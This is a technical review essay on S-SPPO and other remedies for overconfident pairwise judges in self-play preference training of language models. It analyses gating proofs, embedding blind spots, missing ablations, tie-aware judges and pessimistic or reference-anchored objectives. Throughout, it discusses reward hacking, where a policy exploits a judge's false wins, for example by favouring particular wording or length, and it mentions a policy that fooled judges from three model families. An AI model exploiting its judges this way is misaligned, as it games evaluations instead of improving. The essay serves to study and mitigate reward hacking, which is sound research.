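Chen and colleagues report that the strength of repulsion, λ, matters more. Performance on AlpacaEval was best with λ between about 0.1 and 1 and fell at higher values. They say it fell because two answers from the same capable policy are naturally similar, so forcing their hidden states apart disrupts what the model has learned. They kept λ fixed over all rounds, though they mention some gain from varying it.

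If gating stops the judge's errors from building up, the method's lead over SPPO should grow each round. With gating alone, the lead shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.7 and then 1.4, and with both components it stays at about 2.5 to 2.7. The lead does grow for Llama on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, where SPPO's scores slipped, so the evidence that gating stops errors from building up is mixed.

The overhead is small. Peak memory during training rises from 67.0 to 72.8 GB per GPU because the repulsion term requires the hidden states, and the total time per round barely changes.

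### What the proofs cover

SPPO's convergence theorem needs a constant-sum game, and Chen and colleagues prove that gating each comparison preserves this property. The similarity of y to y′ equals that of y′ to y, so the gate lowers the winner's payoff by as much as it raises the loser's. The average of the policies over many rounds then approaches the equilibrium of the gated game, under the same conditions as for SPPO. Three rounds at η = 1000 are as far from meeting those conditions with the gate as without it.

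The proof doesn't cover the other two versions. In a constant-sum game, the margins of the five samples must add up to zero, because every win for one is a loss for another. In the earlier table, the targets based on average similarity add up to −225. The shortcut keeps the sum at zero, but it multiplies every margin for a prompt by the same number, which is equivalent to using a smaller η for that prompt. If the number never changed, the policy would still move towards the original game's equilibrium, including its false wins, but more slowly. In practice the number changes with the pair, so neither game describes the training exactly.

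For the version in the proof, an answer that beats every other answer still does so after gating, provided no similarity is exactly 1. The gated game's equilibrium therefore gives only that answer. This is reassuring if the answer really is the best, but gating also preserves an arbitrary win between two paraphrases.

When preferences form a cycle, gating moves the equilibrium. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. The equilibrium gives each answer a third of the probability. Now suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.9, while C has a similarity of 0.2 to both. The margins of 0.4 become

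A over B: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04

B over C: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

C over A: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

In a three-way cycle, each answer's share at equilibrium is proportional to the margin between the other two. A and B therefore get 47% each, and C gets 6%.

C loses most of its share even though the gate treats its win and its loss alike. If A and B mean the same thing, a calibrated judge would score C equally well against both. The overconfident judge's real mistake is scoring C as beating one and losing to the other. The gate weakens only the preference between A and B, so it leaves this mistake in place.

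Chen and colleagues give a separate result for the repulsion term. They add it to the game's payoffs and show that, at the new equilibrium, no opponent can win the original gated game more than ½ + 2λM of the time. M is the largest size the repulsion term can have, which is 1 for hidden states scaled to length 1. With M = 1, the bound at λ = 1 is 2.5, which is uninformative because a win rate can't exceed 1. The bound is informative only when λ is below 0.25. At λ = 0.1, it limits an opponent to winning 70% of the time. The result describes an equilibrium and doesn't prove that training reaches it.

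### Small edits that change the answer

The most serious objection to gating is that some answers look alike but differ in quality, such as the calculations ending in 408 and 418. Chen and colleagues justify the gate partly by citing Lee and Yoon (2025), whose theoretical work suggests that a robust reward should change little when an action changes slightly. They treat the difference between near-identical answers as such a slight change, which works for paraphrases but not for the two calculations.

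Embeddings miss some of these differences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) takes a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating one of the two sentences raises the similarity to 0.98, so a gate would shrink the margin between the contradictory sentences twice as much. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tests embedding models on small edits that change a sentence's meaning. Negation confused the models about 29% of the time, and replacing a word with a more general one confused them about 9% of the time.

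Shared wording seems to cause much of the trouble. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compares edits that reverse a text's meaning with faithful restatements. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did. But the reversals kept most of the original words, while the restatements replaced nearly all of them. After adjustment for shared wording, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. So encoders do respond to meaning, but a large change in wording can hide this response.

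S-SPPO's gate will weaken some correct verdicts between answers that differ in one important word. It will also be too weak for paraphrases that use different words throughout, which are probably the near-identical pairs that add the most noise to SPPO's updates.

Chen and colleagues reply that the gate is safe even when the encoder is wrong, because the judge still determines which answer wins and the gate only weakens the training update. At worst, they argue, the policy learns less from a pair than it should.

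That is true of any single pair under the shortcut, but the policy learns from many pairs at once. Suppose three pairs in a batch reward careful arithmetic, each with a target of 400, and in a fourth the judge mistakenly rewards carelessness just as strongly. The net push is 3 × 400 − 400 = +800, in favour of care. If the three correct pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the fourth has 0.3, gating shrinks their targets to 20 each and 280. The net push becomes 3 × 20 − 280 = −220, so the combined update now favours carelessness even though no individual verdict has changed direction.

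The reply also doesn't apply to the version of the gate in the proofs, which preserves the game but can reverse an answer's direction. In the earlier table, gating each comparison changes the fourth paraphrase's target from −200 to +65, which is an improvement because the paraphrase is as good as the others. In the cycle, however, the direction can change for no good reason. A policy that always answers A has a 58% win rate against one that answers B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, but gating lowers that win rate to 40%. The proof doesn't cover the version that never reverses an answer's direction.

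Chen and colleagues tested the final models on GSM8K. S-SPPO scored 44.2% on Mistral and 78.9% on Llama, compared with 44.0% and 78.2% for SPPO, a difference of about three and nine problems out of 1,319. Gating evidently did no great harm to mathematics, but most UltraFeedback prompts aren't mathematical, so few training pairs would have had answers whose correctness depended on a single digit. Chen and colleagues limit their main claim to general language tasks and suggest specialised encoders for mathematics and code.

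### The missing experiments

S-SPPO changes several things at once. It reduces the average size of the targets, gives some pairs less weight than others, and adds the repulsion term. To find out whether correcting false wins is what helps, researchers would need to compare it with simpler changes, starting from an SPPO model trained with the same code and several random seeds. None of the following comparisons appears in the paper:

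- Shrink every margin by the same factor, equal to the average that the gate applies. Chen and colleagues don't report this average. If most pairs have a similarity of 0.8, the gate cuts the typical target to a fifth, whether or not the judge was overconfident. The closest existing test, in which Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from two answers, suggests that uniform shrinking would do little.
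- Shuffle the similarities, so that each pair gets another pair's value of S. The targets would have the same range of sizes, but similarity would no longer decide which ones shrink. If the gain survived, it would have nothing to do with meaning.
- Drop the most similar pairs instead of shrinking their margins. If those pairs contribute only noise, this should work about as well as gating. A random set of pairs of the same size would have to serve as a comparison, because the choice of data can matter on its own, as it did when Xiao and colleagues kept only the easiest prompts.
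- Replace PairRM with a judge that reports near-ties correctly. SPPO should then improve, and gating should add little or nothing.

The last comparison would test the diagnosis most directly. Chen and colleagues accept that the differences between preference-optimisation methods would largely disappear with a perfect judge, but argue that no such judge exists. The test only needs a judge that is clearly better calibrated on near-identical answers, to see whether the benefit of gating shrinks.

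A round takes about an hour on eight GPUs, so other researchers could run most of these experiments with little compute. According to the paper, the code will be released on GitHub, but neither a public repository nor an independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

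## Which other remedies exist, and what does each one address?

Retraining the judge on ties could correct its confident preferences between near-identical answers, but most other remedies would not. Filters that drop low-confidence preferences would keep these pairs, because the judge assigns them high confidence. Most changes to the training objective only limit how far the policy moves.

The remedies can be compared using the two paraphrases again, with the judge giving the first a 95% chance of beating the second. If these are the only samples, their win rates are 0.725 and 0.275, and SPPO's targets at η = 1000 are +225 and −225 instead of zero.

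### Judges that can report a tie

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. Rao and Kupper added one in 1967, and Davidson proposed another version in 1970. If d is the difference in reward between y and y′, the two versions are

Rao-Kupper: P(y wins) = σ(d − α), P(y′ wins) = σ(−d − α), and the rest is the chance of a tie

Davidson: P(y wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν · e^(−d/2)), P(tie) = 2ν · e^(−d/2) · P(y wins)

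Rao and Kupper reasoned that people cannot perceive a difference smaller than some threshold, α. Davidson instead made the chance of a tie 2ν times the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. Equally good answers tie half the time when α = log 3 in the first model or ν = 1 in the second.

Adding one of these formulas to an existing judge does little to correct its overconfidence. A 95% chance of winning corresponds to d = 2.94. At that value, the Rao-Kupper formula gives an 86% chance of a win and a 12% chance of a tie, or 92% if a tie counts as half a win. Davidson's formula gives 81% by the same count.

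Training the judge on pairs that people labelled as ties has a much larger effect. At d = 2.94, another label favouring the first paraphrase pushes the scores slightly further apart under the ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.05. A tie label under the Rao-Kupper loss pulls them together with a weight of 0.85.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analysed preference data without tie labels, assuming that people who see a tie but have to pick a winner choose at random. Given enough such labels, a Bradley-Terry model learns the probability of a win with ties counted as half, which is exactly what SPPO needs. However, the model understates differences in reward. If e^α is 5, a true difference of 1 comes out as 0.58. Their correction for existing datasets is meant to undo this shrinkage, so it would not help with a judge whose margins are already too wide.

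For SPPO, then, a tie label is useful mainly because it tells the judge at once what would otherwise take many coin tosses.

Liu and colleagues used two language models to look for ties in a public dataset of more than 160,000 human comparisons. Llama-3-70B labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2-72B labelled 3,553. A version of DPO that used these labels outperformed ordinary DPO, and its advantage grew with the share of ties in the training data. However, no people labelled ties or judged the results.

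Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. After training, they used the policy's log-ratios to calculate which translation it preferred in new pairs, and by how much.

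| Training (β = 0.1) | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Standard deviation of d on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| DPO with Rao-Kupper ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

The model trained only on clear pairs gave most tied pairs a probability close to 0 or 1. Training on clear winners alone can therefore produce the overconfidence that S-SPPO tries to correct. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO training made the translations worse. The Rao-Kupper version, which learns to recognise ties, avoided this decline and stayed closer to the starting policy, but its translations were only about as good as those from ordinary DPO on clear pairs.

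Changing only the policy's loss would not help with the two paraphrases, because a judge that gives 95% still labels the pair as a win. The Rao-Kupper loss would begin with a weight of 0.75 on that false win, compared with 0.5 in DPO. The judge itself has to learn about ties. (Having the judge work out its own answer first could help it catch mistakes, but not choose between two correct answers.)

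### Rescaling the judge's confidence

Temperature scaling is a much cheaper correction. Developers divide the judge's scores by a constant T, which they fit to human votes:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ( s(y, y′) / T )

Setting T = 3 lowers the false 95% verdict on the paraphrases to 73%, which halves its margin over 50%, but it lowers every correct 95% verdict by the same amount. Lowering the false verdict to 55% would take a temperature of about 15, which would also lower a 99% verdict to 58%.

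A single temperature corrects only average overconfidence. The judge in the earlier example was calibrated overall but wrong about near-identical pairs, so its best temperature would be 1, which changes nothing. Fitting a separate temperature to near-identical pairs would address the error directly but require human votes on them. Shrinking all margins by a similar factor may also have little effect on SPPO, because Adam would largely cancel the change.

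Another remedy is to consult several judges and treat disagreement as uncertainty. If three judges gave the first paraphrase 95%, 45% and 20%, their average would be 53%. Averaging works when the judges' errors are unrelated. If all three had learned to favour longer answers, they would agree on the longer paraphrase, and the average would still look confident. Shared errors are a real concern, because Zhou's policy learned to fool judges from three model families at once.

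Running more comparisons with the same judge reduces the sampling error in the estimated win rate but doesn't correct the judge's own error. Zhang, Yu and colleagues calculate in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* that SPPO would need more than 100 comparisons per answer to estimate a win rate to within 0.1.

### Dropping pairs with small margins

Developers often discard near-ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues quote the developers of Llama 3, who trained with DPO only on pairs where one answer was clearly better. The practical version of DNO also keeps only pairs with large margins.

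A confidence filter would remove a pair of paraphrases that the judge scored at 55%, but it would keep the pair if the judge scored it at 95%, and might give it more influence. Suppose the judge scores 100 pairs. It wrongly scores 20 paraphrase pairs at 95%, and correctly scores 40 other pairs at 95% and the remaining 40 at 65%. Keeping only verdicts above 80% leaves 60 pairs and raises the share of false wins from 20% to 33%.

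*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) measures the margin with the policy instead of a separate judge. After a first pass over the data, it subtracts the loser's log-ratio from the winner's and keeps the pairs with the largest differences. With TinyLlama, training on these pairs made the policy's implicit rewards depend less on answer length than training on all the pairs did, without weakening their correlation with GPT-4's ratings. The filter also gave higher win rates than selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores, across several models of up to 7 billion parameters.

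This filter might handle the paraphrases better than one based on the judge's margin. Text that both answers share, in the same context, adds the same amount to both log-ratios, so two answers that differ in a few words may have a small log-ratio margin. But once the policy has learned the judge's preferred wording, that margin grows and the filter keeps the pair.

Ko and colleagues justify the filter with an error bound that loosens as the estimated preferences move away from the true ones. They want training to use pairs where the true preference is nearly certain. Their argument fails for the paraphrases, where only the estimate is nearly certain.

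### Agreement between rounds

A single judge's confidence can be misleading, so Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, check whether the judge's verdicts are consistent. They study self-rewarding training, and their diagnosis, similar to the one behind S-SPPO, is that the model has to pick winners among answers of similar quality and its errors accumulate over rounds.

In CREAM, the current model and the previous round's model each rank the sampled answers. The agreement between the rankings gives a consistency rate C, which sets how much the training trusts the label:

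loss = C · DPO loss(y⁺, y⁻) + (1 − C) · DPO loss(y⁻, y⁺)

Wang, He and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding a penalty that pulls the policy's own preference between the two answers towards 50%. At C = 1, the formula is ordinary DPO. At C = 0.6, the initial push is a fifth as strong, and it stops once the policy's implied preference for the winner reaches 60%. At C = 0.5, there is no initial push. In experiments with models of around 7 billion parameters, the method made the rewards more consistent and improved benchmark performance.

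CREAM could shrink the update on the paraphrases if the two rounds ranked them differently. But a stable preference for longer answers would appear in both rounds, so C would stay high.

The method as it stands would not help SPPO, because PairRM never changes. Its rankings of the same answers would always agree, so C would always be 1. A second, independently trained judge could supply the comparison instead. Wang, He and colleagues suggest using several outside reward models where they are available, which again raises the question of whether the models share errors.

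*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to make close pairs less common by taking rejected answers from an earlier version of the model and chosen answers from a later one. As a model improves, its answers all tend to score highly, so an older model's answer provides a stronger contrast. The method beat ordinary self-rewarding on every model tested, and in an ablation the older model's contribution mattered more than the later one's.

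If both versions give the same answer in different words, the judge can still wrongly prefer one. The older model's answers are also probably less likely under the current policy. Ren and Sutherland found that pushing down answers that are already unlikely strengthens the squeezing effect, so the stronger contrast may make that effect worse.

### Training against a pessimistic judge

The remaining remedies change what the policy optimises. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, let the judge change during training. In their algorithm, P3O, the policy moves to raise its win rate while the judge moves to lower it:

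max over policies π, min over judges p: p(π ≻ opponent) − β · KL(π, π₀) + λ · KL(original judge, p)

The opponent is an average of past policies. The last term keeps the judge close to its original verdicts on answers like those in its training data, so it can change its verdicts more easily on unfamiliar answers. Gupta and colleagues print a minus sign before this term, which is probably a mistake in the write-up because it would push the judge away from its original verdicts. PRPO is the same method with a reward model in place of a pairwise judge.

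Suppose the policy uses the favoured paraphrase with share a and the opponent uses it with share b. If the judge gives that paraphrase a probability p of winning, the policy's win rate is

½ + (a − b) · (p − ½)

At the start, a and b are equal, so changing p has no effect. Once the policy uses the favoured wording more than its opponent does, lowering p reduces the policy's win rate. P3O therefore shrinks the false margin only after the policy has begun to exploit it, and only if the last term permits the change. If the judge's training data contained many similar pairs, the verdict may stay near 95%.

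Pessimism can also lead a policy to give untested answers in a preference game. Gupta and colleagues give an example with three answers, where the first always beats the second and nobody has compared the third with either. In the worst case, the third beats whatever the policy chooses, so the cautious solution is to give the third answer half the time. They avoid this by restricting the opponent to answers that the data cover well. But in their language-model experiments, they turned off the setting that approximates this restriction because the starting policy was already similar to the source of the data.

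The P3O experiments covered summarisation and general helpfulness, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the evaluator. The figures below are P3O's win rates against each method's best checkpoint.

| Opponent | Summarisation | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65% | 69% |
| REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 63% | 54% |
| Nash-EMA, a preference game without pessimism | 66% | 33% |

Nash-EMA won on helpfulness, but its answers were about 50% longer than P3O's. When Gupta and colleagues added conciseness to the evaluation criteria, P3O did much better. On summarisation, P3O moved further from its starting policy than REINFORCE did, but its summaries stayed close in length to the ones people had preferred, while REINFORCE's grew longer. Distance from the starting policy is therefore a poor measure of reward hacking.

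### Labels that fade

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) distinguishes two ways that chance errors in preference data can damage a policy. In "Type I reward hacking", the policy adopts a poor answer because that answer won a few comparisons by luck. In "Type II", the policy abandons a good answer that lost by luck. Rashidinejad and Tian construct problems with three possible answers in which DPO, IPO and several related methods each have at least a 10% chance of making these mistakes.

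Their method against Type I, POWER, starts from an objective with a weighted entropy term, which favours varied answers but gives long ones less weight. With weights of one over the answer's length, the loss becomes

−log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺)/|y⁺| − log π(y⁻)/|y⁻| + 1/|y⁺| − 1/|y⁻| ] ) − c · β · log π(y⁺)/|y⁺|

where |y| is the length of an answer and c is a constant. The last term raises the winner's probability directly. That could help when training on 408 and 418 would otherwise make the correct calculation less probable, but it also pushes the policy towards the favoured paraphrase.

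Dynamic labels, which target Type II, would weaken that push. Each label starts at 1, meaning that the recorded winner won. After every update, it moves a fraction γ of the way towards the value at which the gradient would vanish:

new label = (1 − γ) · label + γ · (q − (1 − P)) / (2P − 1)

Here P is the recorded preference for the winner and q is the policy's current preference for it. For the paraphrases, P is 0.95 and q starts at 0.5, so the label moves towards (0.5 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.5, where there is no push. If γ = 0.1 and the policy has barely moved, 12% of the initial push remains after 20 updates.

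The rule's effect depends on how often a comparison occurs, not on whether the answers are alike. A rare but correct verdict for 408 over 418 would lose influence in the same way. If the judge's preference for longer wording recurs across thousands of prompts, the policy can still learn it. The theory also assumes that training uses the same few answers many times, whereas SPPO uses each pair once.

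Rashidinejad and Tian tested the method in four set-ups. In one, which resembles a single round of SPPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.4 | 23.0 |
| SPPO, without repeated rounds | 42.6 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 44.2 | 38.4 |
| POWER | 46.9 | 38.0 |
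| POWER with dynamic labels | 49.0 | 41.5 |

The gains from dynamic labels in these tests are small enough to be due to chance, but chance is less likely because both scores rose in all four set-ups. None of the tests measured the effect on near-identical answers separately.

### Staying near a reference policy

*RSPO* adds a penalty, λ · R(π, π₀), to SPPO's loss, where R measures the policy's distance from the starting model. The penalty raised the length-controlled win rate on Llama-3-8B from 38.8% to 43.7%, in addition to the gain on Mistral described earlier. Its effect also depends on how distance is measured. KL divergence changes with the order of the two policies, and one order shortened the answers while the other mainly raised the ordinary win rate. Combining the two worked best on Mistral.

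To see how far a penalty protects the two paraphrases, suppose the reference policy uses them equally often and the game includes a KL penalty of strength τ. At equilibrium, the favoured paraphrase has a share of

σ( 0.45 / τ )

The first answer's share is 61% at a penalty strength of τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1. The shares would be the same if the judge's 95% preference for that answer were correct, so a penalty strong enough to stop a wrongly preferred answer from taking over would hold back a real improvement just as much.

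*RSPO* proves that the policy it trains converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, without averaging over rounds, if η is no larger than τ. At SPPO's setting of η = 1000, τ would have to be at least 1000. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the policy would then hardly leave its starting point. The guarantee therefore does not describe the models in the experiments.

### Converging on the judge's game

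A fixed penalty also moves the equilibrium away from that of the original game. Magnetic Preference Optimization avoids this by moving the reference policy, which acts as a magnet. Each update maximises

win rate − α · KL(π, magnet) − (1/η) · KL(π, current policy)

After a set number of updates, the current policy becomes the new magnet. Between replacements, the policy's distance from the equilibrium of the penalised game shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per update. Wang, Ma and colleagues prove that, as the magnet moves, the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of the original game, so there is no need to average past policies.

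They say that equilibrium reflects true human preferences, but the proof, like SPPO's convergence theorem, concerns only the judge's game. In the two-paraphrase example, replacing the magnet removes the protection of a fixed penalty. The table shows the favoured paraphrase's share under exact updates with η = 1 and penalties of strength 1. The magnet is replaced every five rounds.

| Remedy | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
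|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a margin filter | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Temperature scaling, T = 3 | 66% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| Fixed reference policy | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Moving magnet | 60% | 71% | over 99.9% |
| Judge that has learned to call the tie | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the first answer really deserved its 95%, every row except the last would be the same.

Moving the magnet (the reference policy) worked well in practice. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained Gemma-2B this way to give safer answers, and GPT-4o preferred its answers to the starting model's 52% of the time after one round and 80% after three. Keeping the reference policy fixed gave worse results. Four rounds raised Llama-3-8B's average score on six general-ability tests only slightly, from 33.2 to 34.0. There was no sign of degeneration in these experiments, but safety training may contain fewer ties than open-ended chat.

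Zhang and colleagues use a different algorithm, ONPO, to reach the original equilibrium. ONPO uses the win rates from each round to predict those of the next. After T rounds, the averaged policy's distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T. On AlpacaEval 2.0, ONPO achieved a relative improvement over the strongest competing method of 21% with Mistral and 10% with Llama-3-8B.

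Their guarantee for the latest policy assumes that the game has only one equilibrium. This assumption can fail with a calibrated judge, because an equilibrium can split probability between tied clones in any proportion. A judge that wrongly prefers one clone rules out these arbitrary splits, which can make the game easier to solve.
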